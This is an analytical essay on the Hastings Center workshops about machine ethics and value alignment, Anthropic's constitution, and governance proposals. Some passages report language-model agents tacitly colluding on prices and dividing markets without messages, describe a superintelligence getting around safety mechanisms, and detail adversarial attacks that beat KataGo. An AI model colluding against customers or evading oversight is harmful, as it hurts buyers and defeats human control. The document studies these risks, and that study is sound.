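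Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that preferences are useful evidence of values but should not be the target of alignment. They would have each AI system meet standards that suit its role, and have the people it affects negotiate those standards. Their proposal keeps much of what Russell's side argued for. Machines would still learn from human responses, and a good assistant would still not assume it knows for certain what its user wants, a point for which they cite the original work on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. But they agree with the ethicists that machines should not aim simply to satisfy preferences.

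### Written values

By 2026 some leading developers were combining feedback with long written statements of how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's "constitution" for its model Claude. Amanda Askell, a philosopher and the constitution's main author, told Valentine (2026) in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* that developers should at least teach models to be good the way we teach people, and that skipping this step seemed "kind of crazy".

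Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that Claude uses the constitution to produce training material for later versions, including conversations in which the constitution might be relevant, answers that fit it and rankings of possible answers. An earlier constitution was a list of separate principles, but the new one gives reasons. Anthropic believes that a model needs to understand why people want it to behave in certain ways in order to use good judgement in unfamiliar situations.

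*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Claude learning always to recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when this doesn't help the person. Claude might also learn that it is the sort of entity that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to, and that trait could affect its behaviour elsewhere.

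This is the problem of Alice and Bob applied to training. A model that suggests a therapist out of something like concern and one that does so to avoid blame will often give the same answer, but they may behave very differently when the subject changes. If Askell and colleagues are right, the ethicists had good grounds for saying that behaviour without reasons is not enough. But Askell and colleagues present the point as their current understanding and do not support it with an experiment.

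In the constitution, Askell and colleagues also address the conflict behind the padded room and the seat belt. They want Claude to consider a user's long-term wellbeing and to respect the user's right to make decisions about their own life, but they give no formula for weighing the two. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude thinks unwise, Claude may say so but should then try to fix it the user's way. In Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), Askell argues that people across cultures share some ethics despite their disagreements. She says we dislike manipulation, for example, and like others to look out for us without being paternalistic.

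This is much closer to the ethicists' vocabulary than to the language of utility functions. The structure also resembles the hybrids that some machine ethicists had proposed, because Anthropic relies mostly on judgement but sets a few absolute limits, such as never giving significant help with a biological weapons attack.

Claude's training owes more to preference learning than to machine ethics. Claude acquires its values from large amounts of data, including rankings of answers, and not from the moral logics that machine ethicists were writing in 2018. Language models have also weakened one of the ethicists' objections. A robot that watches a nurse stop at a bathroom door sees only that she stops, whereas a language model learns from text in which people explain, defend and argue about privacy. For this reason, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think such models may approximate the meaning of many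 moral terms. The patient's daughter could now correct a robot's behaviour in a sentence, even if nobody had programmed an explicit norm. But a model that can produce the right reasons does not necessarily act on them.

Anthropic largely accepts the value alignment researchers' fear of divergence. It wants Claude to put human oversight ahead of its broader ethical principles when the two conflict. Askell and colleagues explain that training is still far from perfect, so a version of Claude could have harmful values or mistaken views. Claude must not undermine the appropriate people when they try to stop or correct it, even if it is confident that they are wrong, but it does not have to obey them blindly.

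Russell's machine defers to people only while it is unsure enough of what they want, whereas Anthropic wants Claude to defer however sure it is. Anthropic argues, as a machine ethicist might, that a good person in Claude's position would accept such a check while better safeguards are being developed. Claude is therefore meant to have moral judgement but not to rely on it in every case. This weakens the ethicists' suggestion that moral intelligence might be enough to make AI safe, although it also suggests that developers still see a need for it.

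The constitution is much better evidence of Anthropic's aims than of its results. The company acknowledges that Claude does not always behave as the constitution describes, and that methods that work now might fail with more capable models. According to an essay in Lawfare, calling Claude a "good person" distorts what the model is as much as it clarifies it, and makes the model easier to market and trust. Anthropic is uncertain whether Claude has any kind of consciousness. Russell's argument about Alice and Bob applied only to machines without it, so the argument may not cover every machine people build.

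Writing values down also doesn't settle whose values they should be. Anthropic asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for comments, but made the final decisions itself. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had wanted everyone with a stake in an AI system to help negotiate its standards, which would require political institutions as well as better training.

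## Whether work on present systems helps to control more capable ones

Workshop participants who disagreed about preferences often had different machines in mind. The machine ethicists mostly worried about care robots and other products that companies might soon sell, while many supporters of value alignment worried about superintelligence. Wallach reports that the participants who did not share this worry thought AGI highly speculative, unlikely, or not worth much attention for the next 10 to 20 years. Participants therefore had to ask whether the two groups were working on different stages of one problem or on two largely separate problems.

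### The positions

Some people who feared superintelligence doubted that work on present systems would help control it. They expected a superintelligent machine to get around any safety mechanism that stood between it and its goals. Engineers can keep a delivery robot out of a nursery by locking the door, but a machine much cleverer than they are might talk someone into opening it. If so, teaching ethics to care robots was irrelevant to controlling a superintelligence, and the only real protection was to align its goals with human ones.

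This is a good argument against relying on locks, but a weaker one against studying present systems, because value alignment researchers studied them too. Russell's group tested its ideas on simulated robots exploring a small map. If such results carry over to superintelligence, some near-term work helps, and if they don't, the value alignment researchers had no tested method either.

Russell told the Carnegie Council audience that if a superintelligent system landed on Earth from another planet, "we are toast". But people will build these machines themselves, so he wanted researchers to design their inner workings rather than treat them as black boxes.

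Other participants expected advanced systems to develop from present ones. Nobody knew what kind of program a superintelligence would be, but its design would probably depend on which methods had solved more ordinary problems first. Wallach's example is deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from data and produce outputs that nobody can fully explain. If researchers learned to explain these outputs, the tools they used would also help with later systems. If they failed, people should arguably not use deep learning for critical decisions, and advanced AI might develop from another method.

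Selman held a version of this view. He told the Carnegie Council audience that he expected specialised systems in medicine, engineering and driving, so people could learn to trust machines one field at a time. He did not expect a single superintelligence soon.

Another complaint was that talk of superintelligence, whether or not the fear was justified, would distract policymakers from more pressing risks and take money from research on them. Shannon Vallor writes that many machine ethicists held this view. Value alignment researchers replied that even a 1% chance of superintelligence called for urgent work, just as a 1% chance of a massive asteroid strike would. The comparison is only partly apt, because astronomers can track an asteroid and work out how hard they would have to push it, whereas nobody in 2018 could be sure which research would make a superintelligence safe.

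A few participants had almost the opposite worry about money, that frightening the public would reduce support for AI itself. Wallach gives this as one reason researchers began to speak of "provably beneficial" AI, since words like "safety" and "control" imply that the technology is dangerous.

### The ten percent question

At one of the workshops, Russell asked whether the participants would want work on controlling superintelligence to begin now even if there were only a ten percent chance that someone would develop it in the next fifty years. Everyone in the room agreed that they should not dismiss the possibility.

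The question was easy to say yes to. If the chance is the same every year, 10% over fifty years is about 2% over the next ten years and 4% over the next twenty. A participant who thought AGI not worth much attention for 10 to 20 years could therefore accept Russell's figure without changing their mind. The question was also only about whether work should begin, so someone who would pay for two researchers and someone who would spend half the field's budget could give the same answer.

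Wallach acknowledges that the agreement left the harder questions open. The participants did not settle how seriously to take the prospect of AGI, or how much to spend on research aimed specifically at it, which already had considerable funding. They also did not settle whether research on nearer problems could make AGI safer.

The last question matters most because it largely determines the answers to the others. If near-term research also helps to control more capable systems, the same money can serve both purposes, and people who disagree about the odds can still support the same projects. If it does not, money spent on superintelligence is unavailable for present risks, and whether the chance is 10% or 1% matters a great deal.

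At the Carnegie Council, Wallach said that the participants had first asked whether short-term work would help with long-term problems, but that Russell thought long-term work might also help with short-term ones. For example, Russell's group developed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning to stop a very capable machine from pursuing the wrong goal, but he thought it would also make an ordinary digital assistant more useful, because the assistant would check with its owner when necessary.

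### The digital assistant

The third workshop tried this idea on a case. Wallach's slides from Asilomar describe a plan to discuss near-term challenges that would "lay foundations for solving the control problem". The plan rather assumed that work on present systems would help to control more capable ones, which was the point in dispute, but it gave both groups something specific to discuss.

They chose a personal digital assistant, a successor to Siri, and imagined it becoming more capable in stages. Assistants could already book restaurants and buy airline tickets. The next ones would learn their owners' preferences and act on them without instructions, and later ones would deal with each other, at first to arrange meetings. Russell also hoped that a working example would persuade other AI researchers to adopt his approach and show what real people's preferences look like in daily life.

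One problem was deciding when the assistant should consult its owner. Suppose she tells it to book a cheap flight to Chicago. Russell suggested interpreting such commands with a rule from Jon Doyle and the workshop participant Michael Wellman, under which the owner prefers a cheaper flight *other things being equal*. The assistant can then choose between two otherwise identical flights, but the rule doesn't determine whether it should save $40 by booking one that leaves at five in the morning. It could ask her about that flight, but it couldn't reasonably ask about thirty such choices a day. Some mistakes are also harder to undo than others. The owner can usually change a flight, but if the assistant gives her password to a fraudster, she may not get her money back.

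The group also had to consider whose interests the assistant should serve. Russell wanted it to be able to claim its owner's expenses. If it correctly learned from her past claims that she likes to charge dinners with friends to her employer, serving her preferences would mean committing fraud. Russell accepted that the assistant would need limits on its behaviour and would have to weigh other people's preferences against its owner's. A machine ethicist would probably add that honesty should not depend on whether the employer's loss is greater than the owner's gain.

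In Wallach's and Russell's accounts of the workshop, an AI assistant mostly endangers other people by acting on its owner's behalf. Later research found a danger to the owner. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion between language models, describes work by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that together exploited the biases of assistants that shop for people. If an assistant tends to pick the first product on a list, for example, the platform can charge sellers for the top position and the winning seller can raise its price. The owner then pays more, although the platform and the seller never agreed to cheat her. Affonso's result suggests that the owner also needs protection from companies that understand her assistant better than she does.

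### Assistants that collude

In his most farsighted example, Wallach imagined assistants coordinating share purchases, or doing other things that benefited their owners but came close to illegal market manipulation. Economists have since studied a similar problem in pricing.

Two sellers can keep prices high without talking to each other, as long as each can see and remember the other's prices. Suppose each earns $10 a day if both charge a high price and $6 if both charge a low one. If only one cuts its price, it earns $14 that day and the other earns $2. The price cut brings in an extra $4 today, but if the rival responds by charging the low price from then on, the seller earns $4 less on every later day. Sellers that care about the future will therefore both keep their prices high.

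*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) discusses "autonomous algorithmic collusion", in which algorithms keep prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to collude. Simple learning programs can reach this result by trial and error, but the paper explains that they were not very practical for collusion because they often needed long training and competitors could exploit them. Language models avoid much of this difficulty because they can work from ordinary written instructions in many different markets.

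*Institutional AI* also summarises experiments in which language models ran simulated firms. Each firm had a memory, sought profit and sold several kinds of goods. The firms divided the market, each concentrating on certain goods, without communicating directly. This is harder to police than the case Wallach imagined, in which assistants plan a share purchase together, because these firms sent no messages for investigators to find.

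It is less clear how often this would happen outside a laboratory. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents in very simple markets. Real companies use different models, instructions and information, and any of these differences might disrupt collusion. But this objection may apply less to digital assistants than to shops. If a few companies supply most of the assistants, many assistants will be dealing with copies of the same system.

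The experiments support studying a near-term case, since a problem the participants foresaw in an imagined assistant appeared in real language models within a few years. They also show a limit to value alignment as the workshops usually discussed it. Both sellers in the example want profit, and each has a program that pursues it as intended. Aligning the programs more closely with their owners' goals would not help the customers.

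### Trusting machines that people cannot follow

In their essay for Wallach's report, Carla Gomes and Bart Selman addressed the same dispute through a different question, how people could trust systems whose reasoning they cannot understand. They took their examples from machines that already existed.

One example came from their own work on the Amazon basin, where planners had proposed about 300 new hydroelectric dams. Each dam would produce energy but might block fish and boats, trap sediment or face a risk of earthquakes. Accepting or rejecting each dam gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible plans, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Their algorithms looked for plans in which improving any one outcome would worsen another. The program could cover the whole basin, about five million stretches of river, and come within 5% of the best possible set of trade-offs.

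Policymakers can examine individual trade-offs on a screen, but they can't follow the whole analysis. Gomes and Selman expected later systems to handle many more considerations at once, so people would get partial explanations at best. They concluded that people would need other grounds for trust. They thought ordinary engineering, with test drives, mathematical checks and backup systems, would be enough for self-driving cars. They were less confident about machines that reason far beyond human ability, and used chess to explain why.

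IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. It examined every possible sequence of moves and replies for perhaps 15 or 20 moves ahead. No person could repeat the calculation, but anyone can understand the method and why looking further ahead should produce better moves. Deep Blue could also guarantee that it would not lose within a certain number of moves if a loss was avoidable.

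DeepMind's AlphaZero, which appeared in 2017, learned chess by playing against itself. It does some searching, but it relies on a neural network to assess whether a position looks like a win, a loss or a draw. Carefully altered pictures can fool networks that recognise images, and Gomes and Selman thought a clever opponent might likewise lead AlphaZero into positions it would badly misjudge. They therefore considered AlphaZero less trustworthy than Deep Blue, although AlphaZero was the stronger player. Selman told the Carnegie Council audience that he did not think there was a simple way to beat Deep Blue. He hoped developers would choose the more trustworthy kind of system even if it performed slightly worse.

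### A proof that a simple program can check

Their most reassuring example came from mathematics. If you choose a number *d* and add up every *d*-th entry in a list of +1s and −1s, one at a time, you get a running total. In the 1930s Paul Erdős conjectured that for any endless list of this kind and any limit, some choice of *d* gives a running total that eventually passes the limit.

For a limit of 1, the proof is short enough to do by hand. After an even number of entries the total is even, so it has to be 0 to stay within the limit. This means that the first two entries of any selection must be opposites, as must the third and fourth, and so on. Suppose the first entry in the list is +1. The rest follows step by step:

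- Entry 2 must be −1, to cancel entry 1.
- Taking every second entry, entry 4 must cancel entry 2, so it is +1. Entry 3 must then be −1.
- Taking every third entry, entry 6 must cancel entry 3, so it is +1. Entry 5 must then be −1.
- Taking every fifth entry, entry 10 must cancel entry 5, so it is +1. Entry 9 must then be −1.
- Taking every third entry again, entry 12 must cancel entry 9, so it is +1. But taking every sixth entry, it must cancel entry 6, so it is −1.

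Entry 12 cannot be both, so no list of 12 entries stays within the limit. Starting with −1 merely reverses all the signs.

A limit of 2 is far harder. Konev and Lisitsa (2014), in *A SAT Attack on the Erdős Discrepancy Conjecture*, used a program that either finds a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions or proves that none exists. It found a list of 1,160 entries that stays within the limit and proved that no list of 1,161 does. The number of possible lists of that length has 350 digits, so the program had to use shortcuts to avoid trying them all.

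According to Gomes and Selman, the program's code was too complicated for anyone to verify. But the program also wrote out its 13-gigabyte proof. Each step was about as small as the ones above, and a short program could check them all in a few minutes. Mathematicians could therefore trust the result without trusting the program that found it.

This method has continued to work on very large proofs. *SAT Solvers and Computer Algebra Systems* (2019) describes a 2016 proof of more than 200 terabytes, which took about four years of processor time to check. The mathematician Ronald Graham accepted it and paid the $100 prize he had offered. A formally verified checker confirmed a later proof of two petabytes, ten times as large. In 2015, Terence Tao proved Erdős's conjecture for every limit.

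By 2026 AI systems were proving well-known open conjectures. OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) that its models had proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on 18 October, and a version was ready the next day in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

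This is good evidence that a present tool can control the work of a more capable machine. The checker can be less capable than the prover, and even a dishonest prover would have to produce valid steps. People must check that the formal statement means what they intended, but that is usually much easier than finding the proof. Outside mathematics, people often can't write such a statement. For example, no short program can confirm that a plan for the Amazon is fair, or that an assistant has bought what its owner really wanted.

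### The weakness in Go programs

Gomes and Selman's warning about AlphaZero was soon tested in Go, in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), including Stuart Russell, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo learned mainly by playing itself, much as AlphaZero did.

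Researchers trained a second program, the adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary had no access to KataGo's internal settings, but it could get the output of KataGo's network for any position. It first won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo looked ahead very little or not at all, and a simple rule against passing too soon stopped it completely.

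Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary against the repaired program, and it found a more serious weakness. The adversary got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. For most of the game, KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

The adversary played Go badly enough to lose to amateurs. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The table shows how often it beat KataGo as KataGo examined more positions before each move.

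| Positions KataGo examined per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions. Searching 10 million would take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Searching more positions helped, as Gomes and Selman had expected, but it was not a practical solution.

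Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the trick from the adversary's games and used it to win more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start that would let a human professional beat practically anyone.

In 2018 Russell told the Carnegie Council audience that people would lose to a superintelligence in the real world just as they lose at Go to AlphaGo or AlphaZero. His later paper shows that even this comparison needs qualifying, but not that people could outwit a superintelligence. KataGo was fixed, so it did not learn from its losses, and the adversary could query it and play against it any number of times. A more general machine might detect the exploit after one defeat, or prevent anyone from studying it.

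Gomes and Selman were right that a learned player could be very strong and still have a hidden weakness that an unusual strategy would expose. Their example was AlphaZero at chess, so the Go result is not an exact test. Wang and colleagues describe a closer one, in which other researchers attacked a copy of AlphaZero that played Go. The attack won 65% of its games when the program examined 800 positions per move. These studies do not confirm Selman's belief that Deep Blue had no simple weakness, since none of them attacked Deep Blue. KataGo also searches only the moves that its network rates as promising, so its failures are weak evidence about a program that examines every move.

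The result also bears on Gomes and Selman's main practical advice, which was that people could trust some very complex systems only after careful testing. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. They found them by deliberately trying to beat a program that ordinary use had shown to be very strong.

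### Attempts to repair the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began to repair the program by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The program soon beat the original adversary almost every time. But when Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it used a slight variation on the same trick to win 47% of games against the repaired program, which was searching 4,096 positions per move.

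Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this repair and two others more thoroughly. For one, they put a KataGo network through nine rounds in which an attacker looked for a weakness and the defender learned to resist it. For the other, they replaced KataGo's usual type of network with a transformer, because KataGo's developer suspected that the usual type judged groups of stones too locally. They then trained new attackers against each defence.

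| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | "Gift", a new trick | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| More practice, to May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by a newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
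| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, by the same new attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from taking one back. The other attacks were versions of the ring attack. People found the differences between these versions slight, and a beginner can learn to defend against them all, but KataGo's defences against one version did not work against another.

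The repairs did make the program harder to beat. FAR AI, the non-profit behind much of this research, reports in *Beyond the Board* that the ring attack on the December 2023 network won only 27% of games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any one known attack took little computing power. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence, so they thought faster ways of finding attacks might eventually allow a full repair. They also suggested letting a program learn from its opponents during use, which would remove one of the attacker's main advantages.

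In July 2026 the KataGo project released its first official version that supports transformer networks, which it describes as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier ones. The new networks may resist the ring attack better. But Tseng and colleagues' transformer did not, so the change of design alone is no reason to think the weakness has gone.

These results support both sides of the workshop dispute. KataGo became much better than people at Go without learning to protect a ring of stones, which most amateurs can do. Greater ability does not automatically remove a system's old faults, so research on those faults may remain useful for a long time. But each repair worked against the known attack and then failed when someone searched for a new one. Participants who feared superintelligence expected safety mechanisms to fail in much the same way, except that they expected the machine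 itself to do the searching.

### Beyond near and long term

Soon after the workshops, other researchers argued that the division between near-term and long-term work was doing harm. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, both at Cambridge, wrote in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the two communities had more to gain from cooperation than from competition. They argued that the standards and institutions set up for present systems would affect how well people could handle later ones, and that thinking about the long term could help people avoid choices that are hard to reverse.

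Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone went further in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020). They argued that the usual labels run together four separate questions:

- whether the research concerns present AI systems or much more capable ones;
- whether it concerns immediate effects or lasting ones;
- whether the effects are fairly certain or speculative;
- whether it covers harms of every size or only the most extreme.

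Price collusion shows why this is useful. It involves present systems, but its effects could last for decades if whole markets come to work this way. It is well established in simple experiments but uncertain elsewhere. It could do great harm without threatening anyone's survival. The term "near-term" describes only part of this. A machine ethicist and someone worried about superintelligence could both have good reasons to study it.

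The scheme makes it easier to see what people disagree about, but it doesn't show whether a method that works on a weak machine will work on a strong one. The ten percent agreement left that question open, and people can answer it only by examining particular methods. For example, a proof checker works however capable the prover is, but KataGo's training on ring positions did not protect it even from a weak player using a new version of the trick.

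By late 2026 the evidence favoured the participants who had expected advanced AI to develop from present systems. Language models are neural networks, like AlphaZero's player, and developers train them partly on human comparisons of their answers, a method related to the preference learning that Russell's side favoured. Wallach had suggested that people might reject deep learning if nobody could explain it, but this has not happened. Companies adopted it for many kinds of work while the explanations were still incomplete.

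Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so it is still unclear whether it will be a different kind of problem. Anthropic's own warning that current methods might fail with more capable models suggests that the participants' fear of this had some basis. But their conclusion that near-term work would not help seems too strong. Even if superintelligence requires new methods, researchers will probably have to develop and test them on the systems that come before it.

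The complaint about money and attention is harder to judge, because nobody knows what donors and policymakers would have done otherwise. The workshops are evidence against its simplest version. Elon Musk gave his $10 million because he feared superintelligence, but some of it paid for a workshop that spent almost a full day on successors to Siri. Such donations can add to the money available for present risks. Policymakers' time is harder to increase, so Vallor's warning about distraction is more persuasive than her warning about funding.

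## The proposals for coordinating research and governance

The participants did not settle how far research on present systems would help to control superintelligence, but the project still ended with advice for people outside it. Wallach set this out in the final report as three recommendations:

1. Industry leaders, international governmental bodies, non-governmental institutions, national and regional governments and AI research laboratories should form a consortium and convene an International Congress for the Governance of AI (ICGAI) by November 2019. The congress would begin to create a new international mechanism for monitoring AI and finding gaps in its oversight.
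2. Universities and colleges should encourage the training of scholars who know AI and robotics, social science, and philosophy and practical ethics. Foundations and government funders should help to establish research centres that cross these disciplines. In particular, they should fund centres that look for ways to make computers sensitive to human values, and support as many approaches to value alignment and moral machines as possible.
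3. Foundations and government funders should help to set up detailed studies of the benefits and problems that AI brings to individual sectors of the economy, starting with health care.

Only the second recommendation concerns cooperation between machine ethicists and value alignment researchers, which had been central to the plan for the workshops. It is directed at universities and funders, but it has no organiser, budget or date. The congress, by contrast, had a deadline and a group already planning it. At the third workshop, Wallach had suggested holding it in 2020 or 2021, but the participants unanimously told him this was too slow.

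Wallach gives good reasons for training scholars who work across disciplines. Universities mostly produce specialists and seldom reward interdisciplinary work, so older academics with tenure often do it. Companies had begun to look for ethicists who understood technology and could not find enough. But a university could accept these reasons and still wait for another to act first. The advice to fund as many approaches as possible would not help a foundation with money for only one centre to choose between preference learning and moral logic.

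The Hastings Center gave this part of the advice little prominence. Its news summary of the project, *Policy Recommendations*, mentions the scholars and the research centres but omits the request to fund work on value alignment and moral machines.

Wallach's proposed study of health care was a more definite project. He wanted someone to examine every AI ethics issue in a single industry, whereas most groups in the field followed one issue, such as safety or transparency, across many industries. The study would cover American health care research, clinical practice and public health, with doctors, nurses, patients' advocates and hospital administrators taking part. It could begin with a broad map of the ethical trade-offs, followed by workshops on each area. Wallach thought the study was urgent because companies were competing for the market and often released products before anyone had fully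 considered the consequences.

The choice of health care suited a bioethics institute. But in an essay on governance in the final report, Wallach and Marchant expected existing bioethical and legal standards to cover most uses of AI in medicine, and the industry to deal with the few new problems. If they were right, a sector with fewer rules might have needed the study more.

### The governance coordinating committee

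The congress grew out of an idea older than the workshops. Marchant and Wallach (2013) proposed a governance coordinating committee (GCC) in *Governing the Governance of Emerging Technologies*, slides for a conference in Phoenix. They published the full proposal in 2015 as *Coordinating Technology Governance* in Issues in Science and Technology. Each emerging technology would have its own committee, and they suggested AI and robotics as one of the first trials because the field had few rules and its disputes had not yet become entrenched.

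Marchant and Wallach's main example of uncoordinated governance was nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at extremely small scales. In the 2000s, American federal agencies, university centres, companies, campaign groups and standards bodies worked on how to oversee it. They produced more than a dozen significant voluntary schemes, but nobody made them work together. Marchant and Wallach compared a governance coordinating committee (GCC) to an orchestra conductor, who directs the players without playing an instrument.

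Suppose that several companies start selling care robots that record what happens in people's homes. A GCC for AI and robotics would have several jobs:

- As a clearing house, it would collect all the laws, standards and codes that apply to the robots and publish them in one place.
- In its monitoring role, it would look for gaps, overlaps and contradictions. It might find that a privacy code tells manufacturers to delete recordings while a safety code tells them to keep the recordings in case of an accident.
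- As an early warning system, it would draw attention to problems that no existing scheme covers, such as robots that record visitors without their consent.
- As an evaluator, it would score each scheme on whether it was meeting its goals and whether companies were complying.
- As a convener, it would bring manufacturers, patients' groups and regulators together to negotiate a solution.

The committee would also follow an order of preference when it recommended solutions. It would first ask whether engineers could solve the problem, perhaps by making the robot stop recording when a visitor arrives. If that was impractical or not enough, it would turn to company procedures and soft law, such as an industry standard for recordings. It would propose legislation only if these measures were not enough. The 2013 slides already described the committee as "mandated to avoid regulation where possible",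 though the first recommendation states that some laws are necessary to deter dangerous practices, protect rights and punish egregious breaches of established standards.

Marchant and Wallach thought that a GCC could encourage an industry to regulate itself by warning that the committee would otherwise propose legislation, which would probably be more bureaucratic. If the industry still did nothing, legislators might take the proposal more seriously because the committee had tried everything else first.

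Machine ethics and value alignment belong mainly to the first step, as technical solutions. A robot that could recognise a visitor's objection, or learn that people dislike being recorded, might make a separate rule unnecessary. However, Wallach and Marchant expected progress to be slow, and thought moral machines would at first be confined to settings where they had few choices. They also thought such machines would be particularly hard to test and certify. If nobody had worked out whether a technical solution was feasible, the GCC could point this out. It would therefore give researchers in both fields a reason to show that their methods worked, but not a place to work together.

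Russell's essay suggests that value alignment could become part of what the law requires, whereas Marchant and Wallach hoped that technical solutions would often make new law unnecessary. He agreed in 2018 that broad regulation was premature and that rules made sense only for particular uses, such as self-driving cars and processing insurance claims. But he complained that drug companies had to prove their products safe and effective, while a few programmers could release an upgrade to billions of people without any outside check. He thought governments might eventually require certain kinds of software to follow approved designs before anyone could sell it or connect it to the internet. These designs might be based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an approach to value alignment.

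### Money, staff and authority

By 2018 Marchant and Wallach wanted an international governance coordinating committee as well as national or regional ones. No country had yet set one up, and the two men had not decided who would pay for a committee, how many people it would employ, who would hire them, or whether it would be part of government.

They had discussed several sources of funding in 2015. A legislature or a private foundation could pay for a trial, or government and industry could share the cost, as the US Environmental Protection Agency and car makers do for the Health Effects Institute. Industry could also pay membership fees, but the International Council on Nanotechnology, the closest existing model for a GCC, relied mainly on companies that paid $50,000 a year each, and this made some campaign groups reluctant to join.

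Authority was harder to obtain than money, because a governance coordinating committee (GCC) would have no power over regulators or companies and would depend on their respect. Marchant and Wallach admitted that the committee would need credibility to gain influence and influence to gain credibility. They hoped that respected retirees from industry, government, the armed forces or universities would get it started. Regulators and companies might then listen to the committee, but a company could still ignore advice that it expected to lose money by following.

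Adam Thierer, who thinks people should usually be free to try new technologies without permission, raised further problems with governance coordinating committees (GCCs) in *Wendell Wallach on the Challenge of Engineering Better Technology Ethics* (2016), his Technology Liberation Front blog review of Wallach's book *A Dangerous Master*. He preferred soft law to traditional regulation and did not oppose GCCs. But he feared that a technology's loudest opponents might dominate a committee and block useful inventions, or that established companies might dominate it and use it against competitors. He also asked what would happen to developers who ignored its guidelines or moved to another country.

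The 2015 proposal for a steering committee with members from industry, government, campaign groups and the public might reduce both dangers of domination. Thierer's strongest criticism was that Wallach had no clear test for choosing between soft and hard law. The GCC's order of preference does not supply one. Under it, the committee should propose legislation when other measures are insufficient, but there is no guidance on how much harm to tolerate or how long to wait before deciding that they are.

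Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, class GCCs as a decentralised option for governing AI internationally, in contrast to proposals for a single intergovernmental agency. A GCC would coordinate existing organisations, which would keep their own powers.

### How voluntary rules could have consequences

Soft law includes technical standards, codes of conduct, certification schemes and statements of principle. In his essay for the final report, Marchant called it a second-best solution. People can write and revise it quickly, and it can apply across borders, but responsible companies tend to comply while irresponsible ones do not. Some companies also use it to look as if they are dealing with a problem. It often consists of vague promises, and some of it is announced but never published. South Korea, for example, announced an ethics charter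 for robots in 2007 but had not posted a final version online by 2018.

Marchant and Wallach's answer was to find other institutions that could punish a company for breaking a voluntary rule. Suppose a company sells care robots and announces that it follows a published code, which requires manufacturers to test each model in real homes before selling it. The company skips the tests, and one of its robots injures a patient. No government agency enforces the code itself, but the company could still face consequences:

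- *Consumer protection law.* The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair and deceptive business practices. It has treated a company's failure to keep its public commitments as deception, so it could pursue the company for claiming to follow the code.
- *Liability.* The patient could sue and use the code as evidence that the company had not taken reasonable care. If the company had followed the code, it could have used this as a partial defence.
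- *Insurance.* The company's insurer could have made compliance a condition of liability cover. Some insurers already required companies that handled nanomaterials to manage their risks actively, because asbestos claims had taught them how expensive an unknown danger could become.
- *Procurement.* Hospitals and government agencies could refuse to buy robots from a company that did not comply. Many large buyers already require suppliers to meet ISO 9000, an international standard for quality management.
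- *Research.* Journals could refuse to publish the company's studies, and funders could refuse it grants.

A GCC could help write the code and persuade the agency, insurers, buyers and publishers to recognise it. Several of them together would probably have more effect than any one alone. Journals and funders would have little influence over a company that did not publish research or apply for grants, but it would still need customers and insurance.

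The FTC's method has the side effect of giving companies a reason to promise little or to keep their promises vague. A rival that also skipped the tests but never promised to carry them out has not deceived anyone about the code, though the agency might find some other unfair practice. A court could also consider the code in a case against the rival, especially if the industry widely accepted it, but usually only after the robot had hurt someone.

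Marchant and colleagues at Arizona State University later collected 634 soft law programmes for AI from 2001 to 2019. The Regulatory Review's *Procurement as an AI Governance Change Agent* (2022) reports that the word "procurement" appeared in only 44 of them, or about 7%. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, who worked on the database, told Tech Monitor that most of the programmes had no publicly disclosed enforcement mechanism. Some may have had private enforcement arrangements, and a buyer can require compliance with a standard that does not mention procurement. Even so, the links that Marchant and Wallach wanted a GCC to create appear to have been mostly missing.

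### Review boards and ethics officers

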